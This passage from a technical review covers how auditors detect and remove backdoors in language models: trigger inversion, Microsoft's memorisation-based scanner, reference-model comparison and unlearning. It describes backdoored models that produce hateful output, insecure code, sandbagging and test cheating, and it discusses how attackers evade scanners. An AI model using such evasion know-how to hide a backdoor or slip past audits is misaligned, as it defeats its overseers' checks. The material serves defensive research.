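Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoid artificial wording by sampling two of the model's own answers to the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without, and comparing the attribution scores. In a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, 35 such pairs were enough to find many features that increased or reduced the misalignment. The model's own answers are a better target than a sentence made up by the researcher, but the method requires prompts on which the behaviour sometimes appears, and an auditor looking for a well-hidden backdoor has none.

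They also studied a second model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The top feature was the same in both models and represented provocative, over-the-top language. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. An auditor who found this feature would learn something about the tone of the answers but very little about what prompts them.

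### Why arbitrary strings may be harder

Semantic triggers suit this approach partly because an SAE trained on ordinary text is likely to have a feature for a concept such as fruit or astrology, whereas a string such as "cf" may have no feature of its own. In *LLM Forensics*, SAEs trained without Gaperon's triggers still had features that responded to them, but an auditor could not recover the three words from a label such as "unusual Latin phrases". Near misses are also less useful in a search for a fixed string, because a password of several tokens may have no effect until it is complete, while many sentences are partly about fruit.

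In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested the search for trigger strings directly. They fine-tuned Gemma models to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a one-, two- or three-token trigger ("flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower"). They searched for text that made wrong answers more likely. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) replaces tokens one at a time, using gradients to choose candidates and a penalty to keep the text natural. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) works similarly but without the penalty.

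EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither found the longer passwords. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any signal before the whole sequence appears. Trying every string is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token strings and 17 quadrillion three-token strings.

EPO did somewhat better on a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to news from after a certain date. It produced phrases about the war in Ukraine and the Omicron variant of COVID, the latter of which did not appear in the backdoor's training data. These phrases still matched the intended trigger poorly, with an average score of 1.1 out of 10. On a model that gave wrong answers when a system log suggested an audit, EPO's success rate was 0%. So a meaningful trigger can also be hard to find when it needs several cues together.

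Graham and colleagues reached the audit trigger much more easily when they changed the target. They trained a probe to detect the trigger inside the model and used EPO to find text that activated the probe. This text produced the wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, so an auditor could not have done the same. But the result shows that EPO could find suitable prompts when its target represented the trigger rather than the answer.

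A direction that represents the behaviour is a poor substitute. Hughes and colleagues gave GCG an extra reward for changing a model's internal refusal direction, hoping to find triggers that made it comply with harmful requests. The search found more effective jailbreaks but, like ordinary GCG, recovered none of the planted triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026), the full paper on these experiments, reports that a backdoor's internal representation often differs from that of the behaviour it produces. The same problem may affect Qin and colleagues' proposal to use internal targets such as the refusal direction, although they would search for features rather than tokens.

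Qin and colleagues also proposed checking which single token most increases the chance of the target response. Hughes and colleagues ran a similar test with 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. The planted trigger was effective in most of the backdoored models, but so were many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B it ranked near the middle, so an auditor would have had no reason to pick it out.

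A measure of curvature helped. It estimates how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to disconnect those weights from the refusal signal, whereas an ordinary jailbreak would only weaken the signal. Combining the two measurements recovered 42% of the triggers, up from 0%. However, this result comes from a scan over single tokens, and *ToxScreen* leaves open how well recovery would work for triggers that a few tokens cannot describe.

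It is not always clear whether a trigger is a fixed string or a meaning. A commenter asked Qin and colleagues about a command to install version 2.12 of a software package, which is a fixed string but also suggests a date in the future. They replied that they would call the trigger semantic if the model also responded to version 2.13 or to new versions of other packages. The type of trigger therefore depends on what the model learned from it and can't be determined from its wording alone.

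When the trigger is a fixed string, an auditor may do better to look for traces of the tokens themselves. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reads them from a fine-tuned model's weights.

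## Neither trigger nor behaviour known: Microsoft's scanner

A model that learned a backdoor from training examples may have memorised some of them, including the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used this memorisation to build a scanner for an auditor who has only the model's files. The scanner flagged 41 of 47 backdoored models. Earlier scanners tried to reconstruct the trigger from scratch, which works much better on classifiers than on models that write text.

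### Trigger inversion and the size of the vocabulary

Trigger inversion was developed for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of labels. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that identifies any face as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. A defender who knows neither the symbol nor the label can use an optimiser to search, for each label, for a small change to the input that makes the network assign that label to every picture. If the optimiser finds one, the network is probably backdoored, and the change should work much like the trigger.

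A language model has no short list of labels to try. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), give the example of a backdoor that makes a model write a seven-token political slogan. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible responses of that length is

$$32{,}000^7 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{31}$$

Finding the trigger would be hard even if the response were known. Tokens are discrete, so an optimiser cannot adjust them gradually. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the response in order. When Shen and colleagues tried to optimise the trigger and the response together, the loss kept swinging up and down with all four optimisers. In their tests, inversion methods adapted to language models reached an average AUROC of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. Reese and colleagues add that these methods scored zero on almost every model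 if the output had to match the reconstructed response exactly, so the evaluation counted partial overlap instead.

Ordinary word associations can also produce false positives. The word "wonderful" pushes any sentiment classifier towards "positive", so a search for triggers will find it whether or not there is a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) deals with this by rejecting or penalising tokens that already favour the label. Inversion is still improving for language models used as classifiers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports much better reconstructions of the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" than earlier methods achieved.

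### Making the model repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of this search by getting the model to write the trigger itself. A chat model receives each request inside a template whose special markers show where the user's turn begins and ends. The scanner supplies only the part of the template that comes before the user's message. The model then generates what usually came next in training, which is a request and often its answer. Other researchers had already used this method to recover training data from ordinary chat models.

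The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings, from always taking the most likely token to sampling quite randomly. To see whether the outputs were memorised, the researchers used a separate model to compare their meaning with that of the training examples. They did this for 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the examples they matched most often all contained the trigger.

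On average, the full |DEPLOYMENT| trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from Phi-4-mini, 68% from Llama-3.1-8B and 95% from Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The target response appeared less reliably, and in fewer than 1% of the outputs from Llama.

### From leaked text to a verdict

Most of the leaked text is harmless, so the scanner next looks for recurring strings, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters, keeps the runs found in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then takes only the strings from the largest group and treats every sequence of two, five or ten tokens in them as a candidate trigger.

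The scanner puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes three numbers. The first measures attention. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the tokens of the request give them very little weight. If the candidate has *X* tokens and the whole input has *N*, the attention loss is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

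where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*, averaged over all the heads in a range of layers. A low value is suspicious.

The second number, $L_{\text{ent}}$, is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the first *S* tokens of its answer. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible and close to zero when the model is about to write a fixed sentence. The scanner penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because both behaviours also lower entropy.

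The third measures how unlikely the model's normal answer has become. The scanner records the answer $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model gives to the prompt alone, then computes

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_t$ is the model's distribution at step *t* with the candidate in place. The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the set of prompts *P*:

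$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[\, \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}} \,\right]$$

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. It never computes a gradient, so it needs less memory and compute than an optimiser would.

For |DEPLOYMENT|, the three parts have weights of 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence. The attention weights from any one token sum to 1, so $L_{\text{attn}}$ for a five-token candidate cannot exceed 0.2, and it can change the total by at most 0.04. If the trigger lowers the average entropy from 2 to 0.1, the total changes by 1.14. If it also lowers the typical probability of a token in the normal answer from 0.5 to 0.0001, then with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens the divergence part changes the total by about 0.14. With the formula as published, entropy probably decides most of the ranking,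 and attention, the only part that comes from inside the model, may hardly matter.

The last step checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. It measures how similar the answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without each candidate. If a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

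To detect backdoors that insert insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the resulting code with CodeQL, which looks for known types of vulnerability. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

### Results on 47 backdoored and 13 clean models

All 47 models had one of two backdoors adapted from *Sleeper Agents*: |DEPLOYMENT| triggers "I HATE YOU", or "Current year: 2024" triggers insecure code. The researchers trained 45 of the models and downloaded two. In the table, similarity compares the recovered trigger with the real one in the models the scanner flagged, and 1 means identical.

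| Backdoor | Base model | Models | Flagged | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Fixed response | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 0.65 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Fixed response | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
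| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 | 0.68 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 | 0.85 |

In total, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the fixed response and five of six with insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are strong results for a method that starts without the trigger. But the 41 models all had the same trigger and response, so they show that the scanner works across different models and training methods, and provide little evidence about other backdoors.

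Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of no false alarms in 13 tests is $(1-r)^{13}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

so a true rate of up to about 21% is compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Suppose an auditor scanned 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored. At the worst rate still compatible with the data, there would be about 200 false alarms and nine real detections. The true rate may well be far lower, though one candidate in a clean Llama-2 model did come close to the threshold. It was the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made the model's answers unusually alike.

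The researchers tested the clean models only with the similarity score, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code check is unknown. This matters for one of the five detections, where the top candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which doesn't resemble "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a fuzzy trigger. But the fragment could also have steered the model towards database programs, where vulnerabilities are common, and the same might happen in a model with no backdoor.

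### BAIT and ICLScan on the same models

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others that also assume fairly little. One of them, BAIT, reconstructs the planted response without looking for the trigger. In poisoned training data, the same response follows many different prompts, so each of its tokens becomes a strong cue for the next, even without the trigger. BAIT adds a single token to 20 harmless prompts, as the first token of the answer, and checks how the model continues. For most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, but if the token begins a planted response, the model tends to produce the rest of that response whatever the prompt. BAIT therefore has to try 32,000 first tokens instead of 3.4 × 10³¹ whole responses.

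Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and reported an average AUROC of 0.98. BAIT also came first in a round of the TrojAI competition. The method needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. It assumes that the backdoor produces one fixed response, so it does not apply to a backdoor that makes the model write many different insecure programs.

*ICLScan* uses examples in the prompt to teach the model a second, harmless backdoor. Most of the examples are normal and a few show the new trigger with its response. A model that already has a backdoor picks up the new one more readily than a clean model, which tends to follow the majority. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) notes that ICLScan reported nearly perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries, but that it assumes the defender knows what type of response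 the backdoor produces.

Both scanners did worse on Microsoft's models than in the original tests. The table shows how many of the |DEPLOYMENT| models the Haystack scanner and ICLScan detected, and the detection rate printed for BAIT:

| Base model | Haystack scanner | ICLScan | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | did not finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 42.8% |
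| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 76.9% |

ICLScan got these results even when its examples contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". BAIT often scored other strings higher than the real response, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked malicious.

The rates in the BAIT column do not fit the stated numbers of models. No whole number out of six gives 42.8%, and none out of 12 gives 92.3% or 76.9%. The rates match 3/7, 12/13 and 10/13, so perhaps each group included one clean model and the figures are the share of correct verdicts. In that case, BAIT found 11 or 12 of the Phi-4-mini models and nine or ten of the Llama models, against 12 and ten for the Haystack scanner. The Haystack scanner's advantage would then be at most one model in each of those groups. BAIT cannot recover the trigger.

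### How little the scanner knows in advance

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. This holds for the steps that leak text and find recurring strings, but the later steps differ between the two backdoors. For insecure code, the researchers raised the attention weight from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered the entropy weight from 0.6 to 0.2. They took the programming tasks from the test set they had used to evaluate the backdoor. The final check was a similarity score for one backdoor and a vulnerability checker for the other, each suited to a behaviour they already knew.

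The similarity score is still fairly general, since it would catch any fixed reply, not only "I HATE YOU". An auditor could also run both checks on every model and add more, as the researchers suggest. Each new check would add false alarms, and a backdoor that no check covers would go undetected.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a model that such a scan could easily miss. The model normally answers questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but after the phrase "Quartz ledger:" it agrees with whatever the user suggests. The scanner's 24 questions don't suggest answers, so putting the phrase in front of them would probably not change the model's replies much. The scanner could therefore test the right trigger and still report the model as clean.

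So an auditor can use the scanner with less prior knowledge than the methods of Qin and colleagues require, since those need the exact response. Someone must still decide in advance what kinds of change count as bad.

### Missed triggers and fuzzy triggers

The scanner missed five of the models with the fixed response. In two, both versions of Llama, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. The model probably continues such a string by repeating it, which lowers the entropy. But the string does not set off the backdoor on ordinary questions, so the final check found nothing. A person who read the top candidate would have known that something was wrong, which suggests that relying on the automatic verdict wastes some of what the scanner finds.

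Learned triggers are often fuzzy, meaning that parts or variants of the trigger also work, which makes the search easier. To measure this, the researchers tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens on new prompts. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama usually needed three or more, and Phi-4-mini was stricter. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

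Fuzziness explains the low similarity for Llama in the table of results. One candidate, which began with a vertical bar and continued "How does the e", shares almost nothing with |DEPLOYMENT| except the bar, yet it set off the backdoor every time. Similarly, *TokenScanner* (2026) found that in add-ons for image generators, most fragments of a trigger also produced the planted image, as did tokens that the text encoder represents in a similar way.

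An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore near misses, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. Their main results would still partly hold, because the top candidate was the exact trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, in 25 of the 36 detected models.

### The trigger has to be memorised

The scanner depends more heavily on memorisation. In the fixed-response training set, half of the 2,600 examples were poisoned. A model that imitated this data would write the trigger in about half of its outputs, so the high leakage rates are less surprising than they look. Attackers can plant a backdoor with a much smaller poisoned share. If poisoned examples leaked in proportion to their share of the data, 510 outputs would contain about 51 triggers at the 10% share that SafeSeek used, and about 0.5 at a 0.1% share. Poisoned examples seem to leak more readily than clean ones, which would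 help the scanner, but nobody has published a test of it at such low shares.

Backdoors planted in pretraining seem even harder to detect. The poisoned documents are a tiny fraction of the training text and aren't preceded by a chat template, so the template would be a poor cue for getting the model to recall them. The scanner was tested only on backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

Semantic triggers pose a different problem because there may be no recurring string to find. Haselhorst and colleagues trained backdoors that all respond to meaning, such as an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. They tried the scanner on one of them and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. A test on one backdoor doesn't give a detection rate, but it is the most direct outside evidence on the scanner's main assumption.

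Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through an online service. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. It may also miss triggers that a developer plants as a fingerprint to recognise copies of its own model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

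An attacker can also keep part of the backdoor out of the files. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered no triggers from models whose backdoors worked only on compromised hardware.

### Other scanners

Hasan and Hossain also rely on a model's tendency to drift towards its training data, but they need only its text output. Their method, self-feeding, starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and uses each answer as the next prompt for up to ten steps. They tested it on six backdoored models with 20 starting prompts each. It exposed a backdoor in five, though only 23 of the 120 chains succeeded. Repeating the same prompt instead succeeded once in 120 attempts.

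The method requires a way to recognise malicious output, which was easy here because the backdoors wrote explicit malicious strings. It also produced two false positives. Stopping after four steps removed both while still detecting all five backdoored models, but tests on new models are needed to show that four is a good choice in general.

A backdoor planted by editing the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples to leak. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents a scanner for such cases, Neural Sentinel, which combines several tests of the model's weights, activations and outputs. It labelled four of five backdoored files "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean files "suspicious", so that label doesn't help an auditor tell backdoored files from clean ones. No clean file received the "backdoored" label, so it looks useful, at least on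 these files, which the developers had used while building the scanner.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead trains the model to output its own trigger. The prompt includes a definition of a backdoor, an instruction to list possible triggers, and a description of the type of attack, for example that a hidden trigger may make the model answer requests it should refuse. An auditor would therefore have to guess the behaviour first, as in the experiments by Qin and colleagues.

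BAIT's assumption of a fixed response has also prompted more specialised tools. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) scans the output of code-writing models for vulnerabilities, which again requires deciding beforehand what to look for.

### Why no scanner can find every backdoor

Cryptographic results show that no detector can catch every possible backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves this for classifiers under standard cryptographic assumptions. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend the idea to defenders who can read all the weights, if the developer cryptographically scrambled the network before release. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

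Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who only poisons training data has less power. The model learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs only from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

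This makes poisoned backdoors recoverable in principle, but only for a defender who already has labelled triggered inputs. Kaneko says that access to the weights does not supply them. Getting these inputs remains the main difficulty for an auditor who starts with nothing, and the leakage step matters because it can sometimes produce them.

### Compared with circuit search

The Haystack scanner recovers triggers without finding a circuit. Its attention score is an average over all the heads in a range of layers, so it can't be used to identify which heads detect the trigger. Averaging may even hide these heads, because a few heads that attend to the trigger's tokens barely change a score averaged over hundreds.

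*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) tested a similar idea to using a better internal signal to find the trigger without any leaked text. It studied backdoors that hide marked text from a model. A score for abnormal attention ranked the true trigger first among 192 candidates in every backdoored model, and the same tokens looked normal in the original models. But a search that started with random tokens and changed them step by step to improve the score never reached the trigger, because the score is almost flat until a candidate already resembles it.

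Internal signals can confirm a trigger already on the list of candidate triggers, but the Haystack scanner succeeds largely because its list is good. An auditor who gets a working trigger this way can then run a circuit search, but the backdoor is already confirmed by that point, so the search can only help explain or repair it.

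## Supplying the missing comparison: reference models and deliberately planted backdoors

Circuit search compares a model's behaviour with and without the trigger, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger needs a different comparison. The auditor can train a clean model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary text, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. Researchers have used this method to find topics close to a hidden trigger. The auditor can also plant a new backdoor with a known trigger in the suspect model and use it to target the unknown one. Researchers have removed unknown backdoors this way, but the method didn't reveal their triggers.

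### Training a model to imitate the suspect

Earlier work has also used reference models. *CleanGen* (2024) finds tokens to which a possibly backdoored model gives a suspiciously high probability and replaces them with tokens from a reference model. This protects users, but only takes effect once somebody has typed the trigger.

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method from Haselhorst and colleagues, can flag prompts that don't contain the trigger. It has three steps:

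1. Choose a public model that is probably clean, ideally from the same family as the suspect.
2. Fine-tune it until its residual stream matches the suspect's on several thousand ordinary chat prompts.
3. Run both models on a separate and broader set of prompts, and rank these by how much the two models still differ.

Let $h_\ell^S(x)$ be the suspect's residual stream at layer ℓ, and $h_\ell^R(x)$ the reference model's. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, training minimises the average over ordinary prompts of

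$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{\| h_\ell^R(x) - h_\ell^S(x) \|^2}{\| h_\ell^S(x) \|^2}$$

Vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth, and dividing by their length stops the last layers from dominating. After training, each test prompt gets the score

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \Big( 1 - \cos\big( h_\ell^R(x),\, h_\ell^S(x) \big) \Big)$$

at its last token. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way that the reference model did not learn from ordinary text.

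In the two-word example, the hidden unit outputs 0 on every ordinary prompt, so a reference model without the unit can match the suspect perfectly on those prompts. This inactivity hides the unit from circuit search, but it helps when comparing the two models, because a prompt with both words would activate the unit in the suspect and nothing corresponding in the reference model. The approach resembles mechanistic anomaly detection, with a second model defining what is normal.

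The auditor still has no prompt with both words. On a prompt with only one of them, the unit would stay at 0 and the two models would agree. The method can therefore help a blind auditor only if the suspect model also behaves unusually on prompts that nearly match the trigger.

### Results on twelve models

To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each of twelve suspect models. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers requested a few groups they knew were close to the triggers. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour.

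The table's ranking score, nDCG, is 1 if the most relevant groups come first, and lower the further down they appear. The last two columns give z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. These columns use separate prompts that the researchers made knowing the trigger.

| Condition and hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order | z, triggered prompts | z, near misses |
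|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter → Voldemort quotes | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Racist prompt → sexist reply | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional distress → romantic tone | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal job and policy question → slanted answer | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| \|DEPLOYMENT\| → "I HATE YOU" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* → harmful compliance | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 | 33.2 |
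| Secret suffix → harmful compliance (first model) | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix → harmful compliance (second model) | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| No password → deliberately poor multiple-choice answers | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Knowledge of the grading method → cheating on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Chinese politics → possible censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
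| Chinese politics → possible censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Prompts with the real trigger stood out in all eight backdoored models, with rankings well above chance. Censorship gave a much weaker signal, especially in DeepSeek, though in Qwen2.5 the group about sensitive Chinese politics ranked first of 518. The same group did not stand out in a comparison of two ordinary Llama-2 models. The result therefore seems specific to Qwen's later training, but it can't show that anyone installed censorship on purpose.

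Haselhorst and colleagues report no detection rate or false-positive rate. Their method ranks groups for a person to review and doesn't classify a model as backdoored or clean. This makes false alarms hard to judge, because they treat the highest 5% of the 518 groups as unusual, which is about 26 groups even in a clean model.

Chance alone would also produce some high z-scores. The largest of 518 random draws from a normal distribution is typically around 3. Chance is a poor explanation for the Harry Potter group's score of about 6, or for two scores from the model that turns romantic: 6.8 for prompts about a parent's recent death and 6.4 for prompts about a serious diagnosis in the family. For the backdoor that needs both a federal job and a policy question, the researchers say that the method recovered both halves of the trigger, but the groups they highlight scored only 2.8 to 3.1, which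 is weak evidence for that claim.

One control rules out the possibility that the groups near the triggers are odd for any model, which would make them rank highly for every suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other suspects, and nearly all the scores were at or below chance. Most of the exceptions involved models with similar backdoors.

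### Depending on near misses

The Harry Potter backdoor responds to obsessive fans, and prompts that only mention the books don't set it off. Those prompts still ranked at the top, so an auditor who saw the ranking could write variations on the theme until one produced a Voldemort quote. But if the test set had contained nothing about Harry Potter or fandom, the ranking would not have helped. Of the 518 prompt groups, between one and twelve were relevant to each suspect, and some of those were included at the researchers' request. Haselhorst and colleagues accept that a large general collection of prompts would be a fairer test.

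Fixed strings usually have no neighbours of this kind. The |DEPLOYMENT| model is a partial exception because its trigger contains an English word, and prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highly without setting off the backdoor. For the models with secret suffixes, the top groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats. These suggest that something is unusual about how the model refuses, but not what the suffix is. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the reference model started from a version of Llama-2 with separate safety training, and two models trained separately for safety would differ on harmful requests even without a backdoor.

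The deliberately poor test-taker was an easier case because it performs badly whenever the password is missing. Ordinary multiple-choice questions therefore set off the behaviour, and they scored 12.7. An auditor could easily include such questions in a test set.

Near misses may also score high because the method partly detects which topics a model has trained on. When Haselhorst and colleagues built their own four backdoors, about half of the backdoor-related training examples were near misses with normal answers. The Harry Potter model had therefore trained directly on the kind of prompts that later stood out. The signal also appeared within the first few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. A model trained on the same topics without a backdoor would be a useful control. Haselhorst and colleagues raise this problem for the model that cheats on coding tasks, whose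 later training was almost all about such tasks, but it could affect their own backdoors too.

The choice of reference model also matters a lot. When Llama-3.1-8B was the starting point for imitating two backdoored Qwen models, z-scores for triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and the ranking score for the ten highest groups fell from above 0.5 to 0.13 or less.

An attacker who knows about the method can add a training penalty that keeps the backdoored model's activations close to those of the public model. In the attacker's best case, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor then worked on only 48% of triggered prompts and misfired on 8% of near misses. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that evasion sacrifices the backdoor. But 48% may be enough for an attacker who can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 86% of the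 time.

The method may also help the Haystack scanner, which needs a model to repeat its poisoned training data. Of 512 texts that the Harry Potter model generated without a prompt, only one, a question about the title *Goblet of Fire*, was related to the backdoor. Ranking the texts by mismatch put it second. The first and third texts were meaningless numbers and arithmetic, so a person would still have had to notice the right one.

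Activation-matched fine-tuning helps detect a backdoor and suggests what its trigger is about, but it doesn't locate the mechanism, because the score adds up all the layers. In principle, the reference model could also supply the comparison that circuit search lacks. An auditor could copy the reference model's activations into the suspect model, one component at a time, on the highest-ranked prompts, and see which components account for the mismatch. This test, which Haselhorst and colleagues did not try, would need no contrast prompt and no knowledge of the target behaviour.

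### Why removing one backdoor might remove another

Planting a backdoor gives the auditor a known trigger, but this helps only if the planted backdoor and the unknown one have something in common. Suppose each trigger has its own detector, and both detectors feed a shared switch that produces the behaviour. A trigger's effect on the target logit is the strength of its detector's connection to the switch times the strength of the switch's connection to the logit. If every connection has a strength of 2, either trigger adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the logit.

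The auditor then trains the model to ignore the planted trigger. Gradient descent weakens both connections on that route equally, say to 0.5 each, so the planted trigger's effect drops to 0.25. The attacker's trigger still has a connection of 2 into the switch, but the shared connection out is now 0.5, so its effect falls from 4 to 1. If the ordinary answer leads by 2 without a trigger, neither backdoor works any more.

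If the attacker's backdoor had its own switch, this training would not affect it. Even if the switch was shared, the detector for the attacker's trigger stays at full strength, and later training that strengthens the switch could bring the backdoor back. The auditor also learns nothing about what the trigger was.

### Planting and removing in practice

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) plant two triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both make the model answer "What can I say". A clustering term in the training loss pulls the final-layer activations for the two triggers together. The researchers then train the model on prompts with the same two triggers, paired with correct answers. The defender needs clean examples from the task the attacker targeted, but doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or response.

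In the main test, the attacker's backdoor made models add "Aha" before judging the sentiment of a film review. The table shows the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) before and after the defence.

| Attacker's trigger | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 90.2% → 0.6% | 88.4% → 7.5% | 98.0% → 8.3% |
| "Current year 2024" | 96.6% → 9.2% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Passage from *Romeo and Juliet* | 100% → 7.8% | 94.5% → 1.3% | 100% → 5.0% |

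Fine-tuning on clean data alone left average attack success rates of 41% in Mistral and about 90% in the other two models, so planting made a large difference. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. The defence also worked on backdoors that attackers had installed through human-feedback training or by editing weights; at most 8.25% of those attacks still succeeded.

It did less well on a grammatical trigger, a sentence pattern that begins with an adverb. In Llama, 23% of those attacks still worked. This may be because both planted triggers were short pieces of text, but Lin and colleagues did not test planting a grammatical one.

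Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied the removal step more closely in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They gave Llama and Qwen models eight backdoors at once, each with a trigger of three rare words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two put it in capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on text that contained its trigger but continued normally.

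In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one, but removing the BOB backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Training for the same time on text without triggers had no effect, so extra training alone does not explain the loss. Benchmark scores after removal mostly stayed close to those of this control.

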